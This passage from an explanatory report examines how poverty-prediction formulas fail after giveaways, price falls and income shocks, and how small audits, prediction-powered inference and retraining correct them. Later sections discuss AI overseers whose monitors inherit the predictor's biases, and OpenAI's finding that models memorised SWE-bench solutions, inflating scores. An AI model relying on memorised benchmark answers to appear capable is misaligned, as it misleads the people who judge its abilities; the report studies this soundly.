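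Pettersson and colleagues suggest using the intervals to decide where to send interviewers. A programme would pay neighbourhoods that are clearly poor, exclude those that are clearly not, and survey the rest. In simulations, this delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everyone. After a decoupling, however, the procedure could send interviewers to the wrong places. If a roofing programme made poor villages look clearly better off, the procedure would exclude them without a visit. Pettersson and colleagues therefore recommend a small, recent calibration survey in each region.

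Once there are labels, prediction intervals provide a good alarm. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated one in *Conformal Blindness*, using a test that checks where each true value falls relative to its prediction. In one simulation, the averages of X and Y moved from 0 to 20 and 10, but P(Y | X) stayed the same. The test raised no alarm, and the predictions remained valid. When the averages moved only to 2 and 2 but P(Y | X) changed, the test raised an alarm at once. Such a test would raise an alarm after a giveaway but not in response to economic growth, whereas the stability index does the opposite. Without labels, a monitor can limit its false alarms only by assuming that the model's predicted probabilities are still right, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out.

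### A register of outside actions

Data on features can show that refrigerators have become more common than other possessions would suggest, but not why. A ministry could look for the reason in a dated register of subsidies, tariff changes, product launches and rule changes, which would also list the features each entry could affect. The first three entries in this example are real and the others are invented.

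| Date | Action | Features it could affect | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | GiveDirectly pays Kenyan households with thatched roofs | Roof material | Metal roofs on homes with few other assets |
| By September 2019 | India provides 80 million free gas connections | Cooking fuel | Gas in homes with few other assets |
| September 2024 | India stops excluding refrigerator owners from its housing scheme | Reported refrigerators | A rise in reports without a rise in sales |
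| March | A tariff on refrigerators ends | Refrigerators | More refrigerators at every level of wealth |
| June | A phone company offers free messaging | Calls and texts | Fewer calls by people who use mobile data |
| October | A fuel subsidy ends | None | No change in features, but lower consumption |

The fuel subsidy is the most important entry, because nothing in the registry would change when it ended. An official who knew the date could at least treat the formula's estimates as suspect from October. The rule change is easy to overlook because it doesn't provide refrigerators. It would only give families that used to hide one less reason to do so, as with the televisions in Indonesia's census.

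The comparison is much stronger when it uses both place and time. If refrigerators become unexpectedly common only in the districts where a distribution took place, and only after it began, the distribution is very probably the cause. A match in time alone is weak evidence, because if the register has an entry about refrigerators every six months, any jump in ownership will fall within three months of one. Analysts should therefore write down which features each action could affect, and in which direction, before they look at the data.

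An analyst could also use the register to correct the estimate if its records were good enough. If it showed that the government had given away 252 refrigerators, the analyst could subtract them from the 652 owners, and the old predictor would again give the correct total of 400 poor households. Correcting each family's prediction would require a list of recipients, as with donated roofs, and a tariff cut produces no such list.

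A register will always be incomplete. Governments can list their own schemes and tariffs, but they may not hear about a charity's project or a manufacturer's discount, so an empty register is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

### Food security and national accounts

A quick survey about food costs much less than a consumption survey and does not depend on refrigerators. Suppose that 80 percent of poor households in the example sometimes go without enough food, and so do 20 percent of the others. If those rates stay the same, the number of food-insecure households shows when the predictor has gone wrong:

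| | Poor households predicted | Food-insecure households | Poor households in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the survey | 400 | 440 | 400 |
| Growth | 250 | 350 | 250 |
| Giveaway | 274 | 440 | 400 |
| Price fall | 250 | 440 | 400 |
| Income shock | 400 | 530 | 550 |

Predicted poverty and hunger move together only after growth. After the giveaway and the price fall, predicted poverty drops sharply while hunger stays the same. After the income shock, hunger rises but predicted poverty does not change.

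Bansak and colleagues propose a way to use such information in the predictions themselves. They combine an older dataset that includes the outcome of interest with a newer one that includes only an outcome that can be measured sooner. For poverty, an analyst would first use the old survey to predict consumption from food security and household features. She would then apply that relation to a newer survey that includes food security, and fit a new formula to the resulting estimates. If food security doesn't help predict consumption, she ends up with roughly the old formula, so she loses little. In tests on asylum seekers in the Netherlands and an early education programme in the United States, this approach had substantially lower errors than predicting from either outcome alone.

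The method would not repair the damage from a giveaway by itself. If the analyst includes refrigerators in the first step, it estimates 277 poor households after the giveaway, hardly better than the old predictor's 274, because under the old relation a refrigerator is still strong evidence against poverty. If she leaves them out of that step, the estimate is 400, and the new formula gives owners a 42 percent chance of being poor and non-owners 37 percent. The true figures are 45 and 31 percent. She would need a reason to leave refrigerators out, such as an entry in the register or a jump in the asset-by-asset check.

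Food aid belongs in the register too, because it can break the link between food security and poverty, just as a subsidy can break the link between eating meat and poverty.

The organisers of the World Bank's contest recommended checking predictions against GDP, which is calculated from different sources. The comparison is useful mainly for the direction of change. A mismatch is good reason to distrust a formula, but agreement is weaker evidence that it works, since GDP can grow while rural incomes fall, and a national average can't show which households the formula gets wrong. GDP can also jump because statisticians have changed their method, as happened in Ghana, so the register should include revisions to the national accounts.

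## Checking and correcting a predictor with a small new survey

An official who suspects that a poverty formula has stopped working can send interviewers to measure consumption in a small random sample of registered households. This audit sample shows what share of refrigerator owners are now poor, which a registry cannot show even if it covers millions of households. A few dozen interviews can reveal a large change in that share.

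### How many interviews it takes to detect a break

In the thousand-household example, the giveaway cut the share of non-owners who are poor from 60 to 31 percent. Suppose an auditor interviews n non-owners and raises an alarm if the poor share among them is too far from 60 percent. The standard formula for n is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the old share and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. For a fall from 60 to 31 percent, n is 22. For a fall from 60 to 55 percent it is about 760, because halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of interviews.

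After the giveaway, a random sample of 63 households would contain about 22 non-owners. The lowest cost that Aiken and colleagues found for a consumption survey was $49 per household, and at that rate interviewing all 63 households would cost about $3,100. A small survey would probably cost more per household, because its interviewers need the same training but interview fewer households.

The auditor should visit owners too, because some breaks affect only them:

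| Event | Poor share of owners | Owners needed | Poor share of non-owners | Non-owners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giveaway | 10% → 45% | about 10 | 60% → 31% | 22 |
| Price fall | 10% → 31% | about 20 | 60% → 60% | no number is enough |
| Income shock | 10% → 32.5% | about 20 | 60% → 70% | about 180 |

The figures for owners are rough, since the formula is unreliable when the expected number of poor households in the sample is only one or two. A careful auditor would interview more households. Still, about a hundred random interviews would detect any of the three events and help tell them apart. Economic growth and a general fall in prices can leave identical registries, but after growth 10 percent of owners are still poor.

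The formula assumes the auditor picks each household independently. Survey teams usually save on travel by interviewing several households in each village, and neighbours tend to be similarly poor. If a team visits 20 households in each of ten villages, and the correlation between neighbours is 0.1, the 200 interviews give only as much information as about 69 independent ones (200/(1 + 19 × 0.1)).

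### Correcting the poverty rate

The same labels can correct the formula's estimate of how many people are poor. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of predictions with a small set of labels. For a poverty rate, their method amounts to

corrected rate = average prediction for all households + average of (actual − predicted) in the audit sample

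where "actual" is 1 for a poor household and 0 for any other. Suppose an audit of 200 households after the giveaway finds 130 owners, 58 of them poor, and 70 non-owners, 22 of them poor. The old predictor expects 13 poor owners and 42 poor non-owners, or 55 in total, but there are 80. It is short by 25 households out of 200, or 12.5 percentage points. Its average prediction for the whole registry is 27.4 percent, so the corrected rate is 39.9 percent, and the truth is 40.

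The corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the predictor is, because any mistake in the first term also appears in the second with the opposite sign. This holds only if the audited households are a random sample of the registry, or were selected with known probabilities. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976.

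While a predictor works, adding its predictions reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision. At the time of the original survey, 200 labels alone would estimate the poverty rate with a standard error of 3.46 points, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth. Adding the predictions cuts this to 3.00 points, the same as 267 labels would give without them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by about the share of variation that the predictions explain. The refrigerator explains a quarter of the variation in poverty, so 150 labels with the predictions give about the same precision as 200 without them.

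Gains on real surveys can be smaller. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. When estimating an average, using predictions from models trained on survey data helped as much as adding 7 to 12 percent more respondents, and using predictions from language models helped less.

Comparisons within a country can be wrong even when the national average is correct. Suppose the government gives away refrigerators in half of the districts, and poverty is 40 percent everywhere. The old predictor's estimate is 12.6 points too low in those districts and correct in the others. An analyst who calculates one correction for the whole country adds 6.3 points everywhere. This puts poverty at 33.7 percent in the districts that received refrigerators and 46.3 percent in the others, so the giveaway appears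 to have cut poverty by 12.6 points. Mozer proves that more labels do not reduce this kind of bias. The analyst has to calculate a separate correction for each group of districts, with enough interviews in both.

### When the old predictor makes the estimate worse

After the giveaway, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.05 percentage points with 200 labeled households. Estimating the poverty rate from the audit alone, without the predictor, gives a smaller standard error of 3.46 points.

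This happens because the audit has to estimate the predictor's average error, and the errors now vary more from household to household than poverty itself does. The predictor gives an owner a 10 percent chance of being poor, so each owner who is poor contributes an error of 90 percentage points. There were 40 such households before the giveaway and 292 after it. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation with the same pattern. With 200 labels, a badly wrong predictor made the confidence interval about 6 percent wider than it was with the labels alone, while an ideal predictor made it 61 percent narrower.

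Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

corrected rate = poor share in the audit sample + λ × (average prediction for all households − average prediction in the audit sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the predictor out. If the registry is much larger than the audit sample, the best weight is the covariance between predictions and actual poverty, divided by the variance of the predictions. The table shows this weight for each event, along with the standard errors from 200 labels.

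| Situation | Labels alone | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best weight | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the survey | 3.46 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Giveaway | 3.46 | 4.05 | −0.28 | 3.43 |
| Price fall | 3.46 | 3.41 | 0.57 | 3.34 |
| Income shock | 3.52 | 3.30 | 0.75 | 3.27 |

The weight is negative after the giveaway because households with a high predicted chance of being poor are now less likely to be poor than the others. An analyst who set the weight to zero, and so used the labels alone, would lose almost nothing. After the price fall and the income shock, the old predictor gives the wrong total but still helps to correct it.

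The best weight is 1 for a predictor that still works, so a weight far from 1 is also a warning sign. With 200 labels, an estimate of the weight has a standard error of about 0.13. An estimate of −0.28 is therefore clear evidence that the predictor has broken, but 0.75 is borderline and could be due to chance.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the weighted predictor is guaranteed to improve on labels alone only in large samples, although Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that their intervals always do. The analyst must estimate the weight from the same scarce labels, and when there are few of them, a poorly estimated weight can add more error than the predictions remove. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and truth, ignoring its sign, exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The correlation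 after the giveaway is −0.13, so by this rule the analyst would need about 58 labels before the method helped. This figure is approximate because poverty is a yes-or-no outcome and doesn't follow a bell curve.

Mani and colleagues also found that the simplest version of the method produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, its intervals contained the true value 87 percent of the time, less often than intervals computed from the labels alone. Using one half of the labels to set the weight and the other half to make the estimate, then swapping the halves, widened the intervals and fixed most of the problem.

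### Which failure calls for which correction

Prediction-powered inference can correct a wrong total, but an auditor may find other kinds of failure. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that the technology company Meta uses to check its own proxies, at four levels, and choose a correction. None of Meta's applications concerns poverty, so the poverty equivalents in the last column are only suggestions.

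| Level | What the analyst checks | Correction if the check fails | Poverty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Whether the labelled cases resemble the population | Give under-represented cases more weight | An audit that reached few remote villages |
| Unit | Whether the proxy tracks the target case by case | Subtract a constant error, recalibrate, or replace a proxy that ranks cases badly | Each household's predicted and measured consumption |
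| Estimate | Whether the proxy gives the right total or average | Prediction-powered inference | The national poverty rate |
| Domain | Whether the relation holds across periods or places | Adjust by the relation found in past cases, and widen the interval if it is unstable | Earlier surveys, or other regions |

One of Meta's failures illustrates why the order matters. The company wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, mostly from a queue of flagged content, and classed 31.9 percent of them as scams. After analysts reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the figure fell to 3.0 percent. They tested three candidate proxies, one based on a larger human review and two on language models. After reweighting, the proxies identified only 17 to 32 percent of the scams, and Meta rejected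 all three.

An analyst who had skipped the first level would have missed the problem. Prediction-powered inference on the unweighted sample moved one proxy's estimate from 13.9 to 10.7 percent, more than three times the reweighted figure of 3.0 percent. A ministry would make the same mistake if it corrected its formula using only families that had appealed against a decision. Darmon and colleagues altered the published figures to protect confidential data, though they say the relative sizes are unchanged. They caution that the reweighted figure is only the best available estimate, because the weights were very uneven.

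In one other of the six applications, a team at Meta needed a measure of advertising quality for individual users, which anonymisation had made unavailable. None of the candidate substitutes passed, so the company did not deploy a personalisation model that would have learned from them.

A proxy that predicts poorly for individuals can also still be useful for comparing groups. Meta's finance staff wait 60 days or more to learn which customers have not paid, and they tested a model that predicts this immediately. Its predictions for individuals were poor, but across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, it accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the true effects and got the direction right 23 times. Meta now uses it to judge whether an effect is positive, but not how large it is. A poverty formula that is too inaccurate to choose families might be good enough to show whether poverty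 is rising.

That kind of evidence requires data from many years. Darmon and colleagues consider the domain checks unreliable with fewer than five past cases, and a country that measures consumption every five years needs two decades to collect five. Regions could be used instead of periods, but not after a national subsidy that changes every region at once.

The package also includes a rule for deciding whether to correct an estimate. Correcting reduces the average squared error only if the predictor's bias is larger than σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of its errors and n is the number of labels. If the predictor has no bias, correcting it only adds noise. After the giveaway, the bias is 12.6 points, so correcting reduces the average squared error with 21 or more labels.

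The rule is hard to apply because σ/√n is also the standard error of the measured bias, so an audit would detect a bias of that size only about one time in six. For an official poverty rate, it seems safer to correct every time, since a ministry can calculate how much noise the correction adds, while a bias it fails to notice leaves an error of unknown size. The evidence for the whole package is Meta's own account of its decisions, which does not include a count of how many later proved right.

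### Predictors that estimate a programme's effect

Evaluators who use predictions to measure a programme's effects need a predictor that responds correctly to the programme. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the best-known method, the surrogate index, to estimate long-term effects from short-term outcomes. The evaluator uses an older dataset to fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term ones. She then applies the formula to everyone in the new experiment and compares the average predictions for people who did and did not receive the programme.

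This works only if the programme affects the long-term outcome entirely through the short-term ones, so that people with the same short-term outcomes have the same average long-term outcome whether or not they were in the programme. The relation between short-term and long-term outcomes must also be the same in both datasets. Darmon and colleagues trace the central condition to a 1989 paper on medical trials by the statistician Ross Prentice, and comment that its assumptions rarely hold in practice.

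Possessions can violate the condition in two ways. In Togo, cash improved people's food security without changing what they owned, so an index of possessions missed the effect. The refrigerator giveaway changes what people own without raising their consumption. An index based on refrigerators would still show poverty falling by 12.6 points, because 45 percent of owners are poor in the districts with the giveaway, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. The method suits proxies through which a programme affects the outcome, as schooling may raise earnings, but owning a refrigerator is mostly a result of income.

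Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, offers a way to judge a predictor before the programme starts. He divides a person's outcome into a fixed level, a temporary change and the effect of the programme:

actual = average + fixed level + temporary change + programme effect

predicted = average + a × (fixed level) + b × (temporary change) + c × (programme effect) + noise

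The multipliers a, b and c measure how much of each part the predictor picks up. An evaluator who treats the predictions as outcomes will estimate c times the true effect, so only c matters to her, but ordinary tests of accuracy mostly measure a. In Reich's simulations, the standard deviation is 1,400 for fixed levels and 600 for temporary changes, and the programme effect is 200. A predictor that perfectly captured only the fixed levels would explain about 84 percent of the variation between untreated people, yet estimate the programme's effect as zero.

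Measuring c requires an experiment that measures actual outcomes, which the predictions were supposed to replace. Reich proposes measuring b instead, using people outside the programme whom interviewers have visited twice. The evaluator regresses the change in each person's prediction on the change in their actual outcome, and the slope is b. Between two models, she should prefer the one with the higher slope, even if it is less accurate overall. If she also assumes that b equals c, she can correct the estimated effect by dividing it by b. With a slope of 0.25, an estimated gain of $10 would become $40.

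The slope is more convincing as a warning than as a correction. A model whose predictions don't reflect families' ordinary ups and downs will probably miss the effect of a cash transfer too, and the slope would have been a useful warning in Togo. But Reich tested the idea only on simulated data, and found that b gives no information about c when the two are unrelated. Errors in measured consumption, which are common, also lower the slope and would make the division overcorrect.

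Dividing by the slope is riskiest after a decoupling, when the programme changes the proxy directly. In Kenya, the estimate from tin roofs was $985 and the survey figure was $556, so c was about 1.8. For building footprint, c was about 0.8. Tracking households that received no cash would not have revealed that roofs responded too strongly to the cash, and dividing by a slope below 1 would have pushed the roof estimate even further above the survey figure.

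### Recalibrate, retrain, drop or replace

To decide which families should get a benefit, an official needs a predictor that ranks households by their risk of poverty, and a corrected poverty rate does not provide that ranking. A useful measure of the ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen poor household has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-poor one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The refrigerator predictor scored 0.75 at the time of the survey, but it scores 0.44 after the giveaway, 0.63 after the price fall and 0.68 after the income shock.

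Recalibration keeps the predictor's ranking but replaces each predicted chance of being poor with the rate measured in the audit. After the price fall, it changes the prediction for owners from 10 to 31 percent and leaves non-owners at 60 percent. After the income shock, the predictions become 32.5 and 70 percent. Both sets of predictions are correct, but the ranking is no better, and Darmon and colleagues prove that recalibration cannot improve it while preserving the order. After the giveaway, recalibration fails because owners are now the poorer group. Without reversing the order, the best it can do is give everybody a 40 percent chance of being poor.

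Retraining fits a new formula to new labels and can reverse the ranking of households. After the giveaway, it gives refrigerator owners a 45 percent chance of being poor and non-owners 31 percent. In the other two cases, retraining and recalibration give the same result if refrigerators are the only feature. They differ in a formula with thirty features, because a fall in refrigerator prices changes what owning a refrigerator indicates about poverty but not what the other features indicate. Retraining can lower the weight on refrigerators alone, while recalibration makes the same adjustment for all households with the same score, whether or not that score depends on a refrigerator.

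Retraining needs many more labels than an audit provides. A model based on phone records may need one or two thousand, although satellite models have adapted with 5 percent of the labels from a new census.

A statistician who retrains a predictor on an audit sample cannot safely use the same labels to measure its errors. In the simulation from *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time when the same 200 labels were used for both. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this problem by splitting the labels into parts. They train on all but one part, measure the errors on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. In the same simulation, a version of this method raised the figure to 94 percent.

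Dropping the feature needs no new labels. It is the best remedy for a giveaway if the formula has other good features, as with roofs in Kenya. The formula in the example has no other features, so every household gets a 40 percent chance of being poor. The estimated poverty rate is right after the giveaway and the price fall, but 15 points too low after the income shock. After the price fall, dropping refrigerators also discards information, because non-owners are still almost twice as likely to be poor as owners. If refrigerators had spread through economic growth, the old predictor would still be right, and dropping them would overstate poverty by 15 points. A ministry should therefore find out why ownership rose before it deletes the question.

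The last option is to replace the predictor or add features that measure something else. This is slow because officials must ask the new questions of every registered household as well as a labelled sample.

| Remedy | Giveaway | Price fall | Income shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Corrects the total but not the ranking | Corrects the predictions, with a weaker ranking than before | Corrects the predictions, with a weaker ranking than before |
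| Retrain | Repairs the formula if the ownership records are current | Repairs the weight on refrigerators | Corrects the predictions but cannot find the newly poor |
| Drop the feature | Repairs the formula if other good features remain | Corrects the total but wastes information | Does not help |
| Replace or add features | Works if the new question is whether the family bought its refrigerator | Works if the new features have not become cheaper too | Works if the new questions track recent losses |

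The error caused by the income shock is the hardest to correct. The shock leaves 130 poor families that own refrigerators, and changing the weights on possessions cannot distinguish them from the 270 owners who are not poor. In Colombia, questions about lost jobs helped direct money to families like these. An auditor can add similar questions to a 200-household survey at little cost and check whether the answers separate poor owners from the rest before the ministry pays to survey everyone.

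## What an AI overseer can do, and where its own measures fail

An official who oversees a poverty formula has to read government notices, follow prices, compare both with the registry and decide when to pay for interviews. A ministry could give much of this work to an AI system built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read documents and answer questions about them. The system could read every notice from every ministry each week, which few officials have time to do. Like any official, though, it couldn't tell from the registry alone whether refrigerator owners had become poorer.

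### The overseer's procedure

The overseer would start by listing the formula's features and their weights. It would then read official notices, tariff schedules and shop prices, and add each relevant action to the register of outside actions. For each entry, it would write down which features should change, in which direction, where, and among which families. It would look at new registry data only after writing down these predictions.

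The overseer would order an audit sample from the affected places if a predicted change appeared, or after an action that lowers consumption without changing any feature, such as the end of a fuel subsidy. Based on the results, it would recommend that officials keep, recalibrate or retrain the formula, or drop or replace a feature.

Making the predictions first matters with a language model, because these models are very good at producing plausible explanations. If someone shows a model a jump in refrigerator ownership and asks for the cause, it will probably give one whether or not the evidence supports it. A prediction made in advance provides a test because it can turn out to be wrong.

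### The procedure applied to India's 2024 rule change

Suppose an Indian state uses a formula that counts refrigerators, two-wheelers, solid roofs, toilets and cooking gas to choose which families receive a benefit. In 2024 the national government stopped excluding families with refrigerators or two-wheelers from its rural housing scheme, PMAY-G. The overseer has to work out how this change affects the state's formula.

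The notices are hard to interpret because official documents conflict on whether owning a refrigerator still disqualifies a family. An overseer that found only the ministry's November 2024 note would conclude that it does. An overseer that finds the conflict should record it and look for further documents before predicting anything.

The government also committed itself to 20 million more houses, and these matter more to the formula than the rule about refrigerators does.

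| Part of the 2024 changes | Features affected | Predicted change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators and two-wheelers no longer disqualify a family | Reported ownership of both | A small rise in reports without a rise in sales | Compare reports with sales figures |
| 20 million more houses | Roofs, toilets, cooking gas | A rise among poor families where the scheme builds | Audit families with a solid roof and few other goods |

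Families now have less reason to hide a refrigerator. An experiment in Indonesia, in which reported television ownership fell by 15 percent, suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose that 60 of the 400 owners in the thousand-household example had been hiding their refrigerators, and that 20 of those 60 were poor. When they stop, the poor share of reported owners rises from 6 to 10 percent. An auditor would need to interview about 300 owners to detect a change this small, so the overseer should compare reports with sales figures instead.

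The interviews should be used to check the effect of the new houses. If the houses raised the share of solid-roofed families who are poor from 30 to 45 percent, about 80 interviews would be enough to detect the change. The remedy would be to score each recipient family on its previous home, using the ministry's records of who received a house. The state could keep the refrigerator question, but it should treat answers from before and after the rule change as answers to different questions.

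An overseer that checks for scheme houses should also expect that check to become less reliable. Under the old rules, a solid roof in a home without a refrigerator or a two-wheeler was a fairly good sign that the government had paid for the house. Since 2024, families that own both can also get a scheme house.

This example was written with hindsight. It shows what a good answer would look like, but it is not evidence that a language model would reach it.

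### Tests of language models on parts of the procedure

Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection*, built a system that links abrupt changes in data to events. Ten statistical algorithms search a series of measurements for these changes. The system groups nearby detections and keeps a group if enough algorithms, for example five, contributed to it. A language model then receives the date, size and direction of the change, with a description of the data, and explains what may have caused it. For private data, the system first retrieves relevant passages from documents the user supplies.

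An overseer would need the retrieval step, because without it the model relies on its training data, which would not include a subsidy announced after training.

The system first finds a change and then looks for events that might explain it, so it can match a change to an event by chance. Such matches are more likely because it dates changes loosely. In a series of 120 monthly figures, it treats detections up to three months apart as possibly the same change. The system also needs a long series, and a registry that officials refill every eight years has only two or three points.

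An older system comes closer to the whole procedure. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to monitor a deployed predictor, diagnose why it had become less accurate, and propose and test remedies. The paper argues that most existing methods respond to every failure in the same way, usually by retraining. If a faulty sensor has corrupted 80 percent of the labels in the latest batch, retraining on that batch makes the predictor less accurate than leaving it unchanged would.

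The diagnosis is a list of possible causes with a probability for each. In an example about predicting diabetes, the system assigns 95 percent to bad data, 3 percent to a change in how the features relate to the disease and 2 percent to a poor original fit. It then tries deleting impossible records (such as ages above 200) and retraining, tries adding combinations of features instead, and keeps the version with the smaller error on new data.

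A ministry could use the same design to decide whether a giveaway or a price fall caused a rise in refrigerator ownership, but two parts of the design depend on labels. The monitor detects trouble by comparing predictions with outcomes, and the final test compares the remedies the same way. Rauba and colleagues also measure the certainty of a diagnosis by how much of its probability falls on a few causes, so a system that gave 95 percent to the wrong cause would score as well as one that gave it to the right cause. The test on new data is supposed to catch such mistakes, and in a poverty programme it requires an audit.

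Neither study covers how to choose an audit sample, and neither tests the whole process from a government notice to a corrected poverty formula. Researchers could run such a test with old panel surveys. They could give a model the official notices up to 2010, ask it to predict which features would mislead by 2016 and where, and compare its predictions with the consumption that interviewers measured in 2016. The model's training data would have to exclude any information about the results.

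### Overseers that repeat the predictor's mistakes

An overseer trained on the same old survey as the predictor learns the same link between refrigerator ownership and poverty. Solozobov describes a popular method of this kind, confidence-based performance estimation, which estimates a predictor's accuracy without labels. If the predictor gives refrigerator owners a 10 percent chance of being poor and classes them all as not poor, the method assumes that 90 percent of these classifications are right. It averages this expected accuracy over all households to estimate overall accuracy.

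Applied to the thousand-household example, with owners classed as not poor and non-owners as poor, the method gives these results:

| | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At the survey | 72% | 72% |
| Growth | 81% | 81% |
| Giveaway | 80% | 47% |
| Price fall | 81% | 66% |
| Income shock | 72% | 69% |

After the giveaway, estimated accuracy rises by 8 points while true accuracy falls by 25. The estimate rises because more households now own refrigerators, and the old predictor is more confident about owners than non-owners. Solozobov notes that the method typically overestimates accuracy after such changes, when an accurate estimate matters most.

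A language model may have a similar bias even if nobody trains it on a poverty survey, because much of what people have written about refrigerators in poor countries dates from when only better-off families had them. Unless somebody has told the model about the giveaway, it could give an outdated answer when asked whether a family with a refrigerator is likely to be poor.

New data does not help an overseer that judges households by the same proxies as the formula. Suppose it inspects recent photographs of 200 homes instead of sending interviewers to collect labels, and rates homes with refrigerators as the formula does. It would find no average error, so its correction would be zero. The estimated poverty rate after the giveaway would stay at 27.4 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent, however many photographs it examined. Darmon and colleagues warn that standard corrections inherit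 the assumptions of the sample behind them, and can leave a bias in place or make it larger.

### Missing labels and false alarms

An overseer that can't obtain labels can still report that a formula is suspect, and why, but it can't determine how many poor families the formula misses or choose reliably between remedies. Lack of authority may well be as much of an obstacle as lack of money, because a ministry that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to postpone the interviews that provide the labels. The ministry could guard against this by giving the overseer a fixed yearly audit budget that officials cannot withhold.

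False alarms become common when the overseer tests many features at once. Suppose a formula has 30 features and the overseer tests each one separately, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round is 79 percent. If the overseer tests only the four features listed as affected in its register, the chance falls to 19 percent. It would then miss any change in the other 26, so it should test those too, but require stronger evidence for them.

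Several policies can also affect the same feature. If a state gives away refrigerators in the same month that a tariff on them ends, the total rise in ownership does not show how much each policy contributed. The overseer could compare districts inside and outside the state, since the end of the tariff affects both. Effects can also cancel out. Some families might sell motorcycles during a drought while a subsidy helps others buy them, so total ownership stays the same and the overseer sees no change to investigate.

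Solozobov points out that false alarms erode trust in monitoring and can lead to unnecessary retraining. The harm depends on what the overseer is allowed to do next. At the lowest known price of $49 per household, an unnecessary audit of 100 households costs $4,900. Dropping refrigerators from the formula after ordinary economic growth would make the estimated poverty rate in the example 15 points too high. It therefore seems sensible to let an AI overseer order small audits freely, but to require labels and an official's approval before anyone changes the formula.

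### Coding problems that the models had already seen

The people who oversee AI systems rely on proxies too. They can't directly observe how well a model would do a programmer's job, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 real problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, then hidden tests check whether the change works. The score was a proxy for a model's ability to do software engineering on its own, and OpenAI considered progress on such tasks when deciding how dangerous its models might be.

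In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The problems come from projects whose code is public, so models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and many of the tests reject correct answers.

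OpenAI tested for memorised answers by having one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. If none of those 82 could be solved fairly, a model could fairly score at most about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

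The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original solution can also supply the unstated name. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

This decoupling doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories. The developers of the tested models caused it themselves, so it was not an outside intervention. It was probably not gaming either, at least for the most part, since companies collect public code to make their models better at programming in general. The effect resembles a giveaway, because the models received the answers without acquiring the ability that correct answers used to indicate.

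OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the best model passed at least a third of those. Some tests check so little of the requested work that an incomplete solution can pass, and a model may also have guessed or remembered requirements that the task description left out.

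The second audit is also a useful test of AI overseers, because AI agents and people reviewed the same tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents that could run the code then examined them, and a researcher, making the final judgement, classed 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and their review classed 249 as broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which make models look better than they are. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent, so the agents were weakest at noticing it.

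Neither of OpenAI's audits used a random sample. The first examined only problems that a model had trouble with, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. The second examined only the flagged tasks, not the other 445. A ministry that audited only families that had appealed would have the same sampling problem.

### Papers that their authors may not understand

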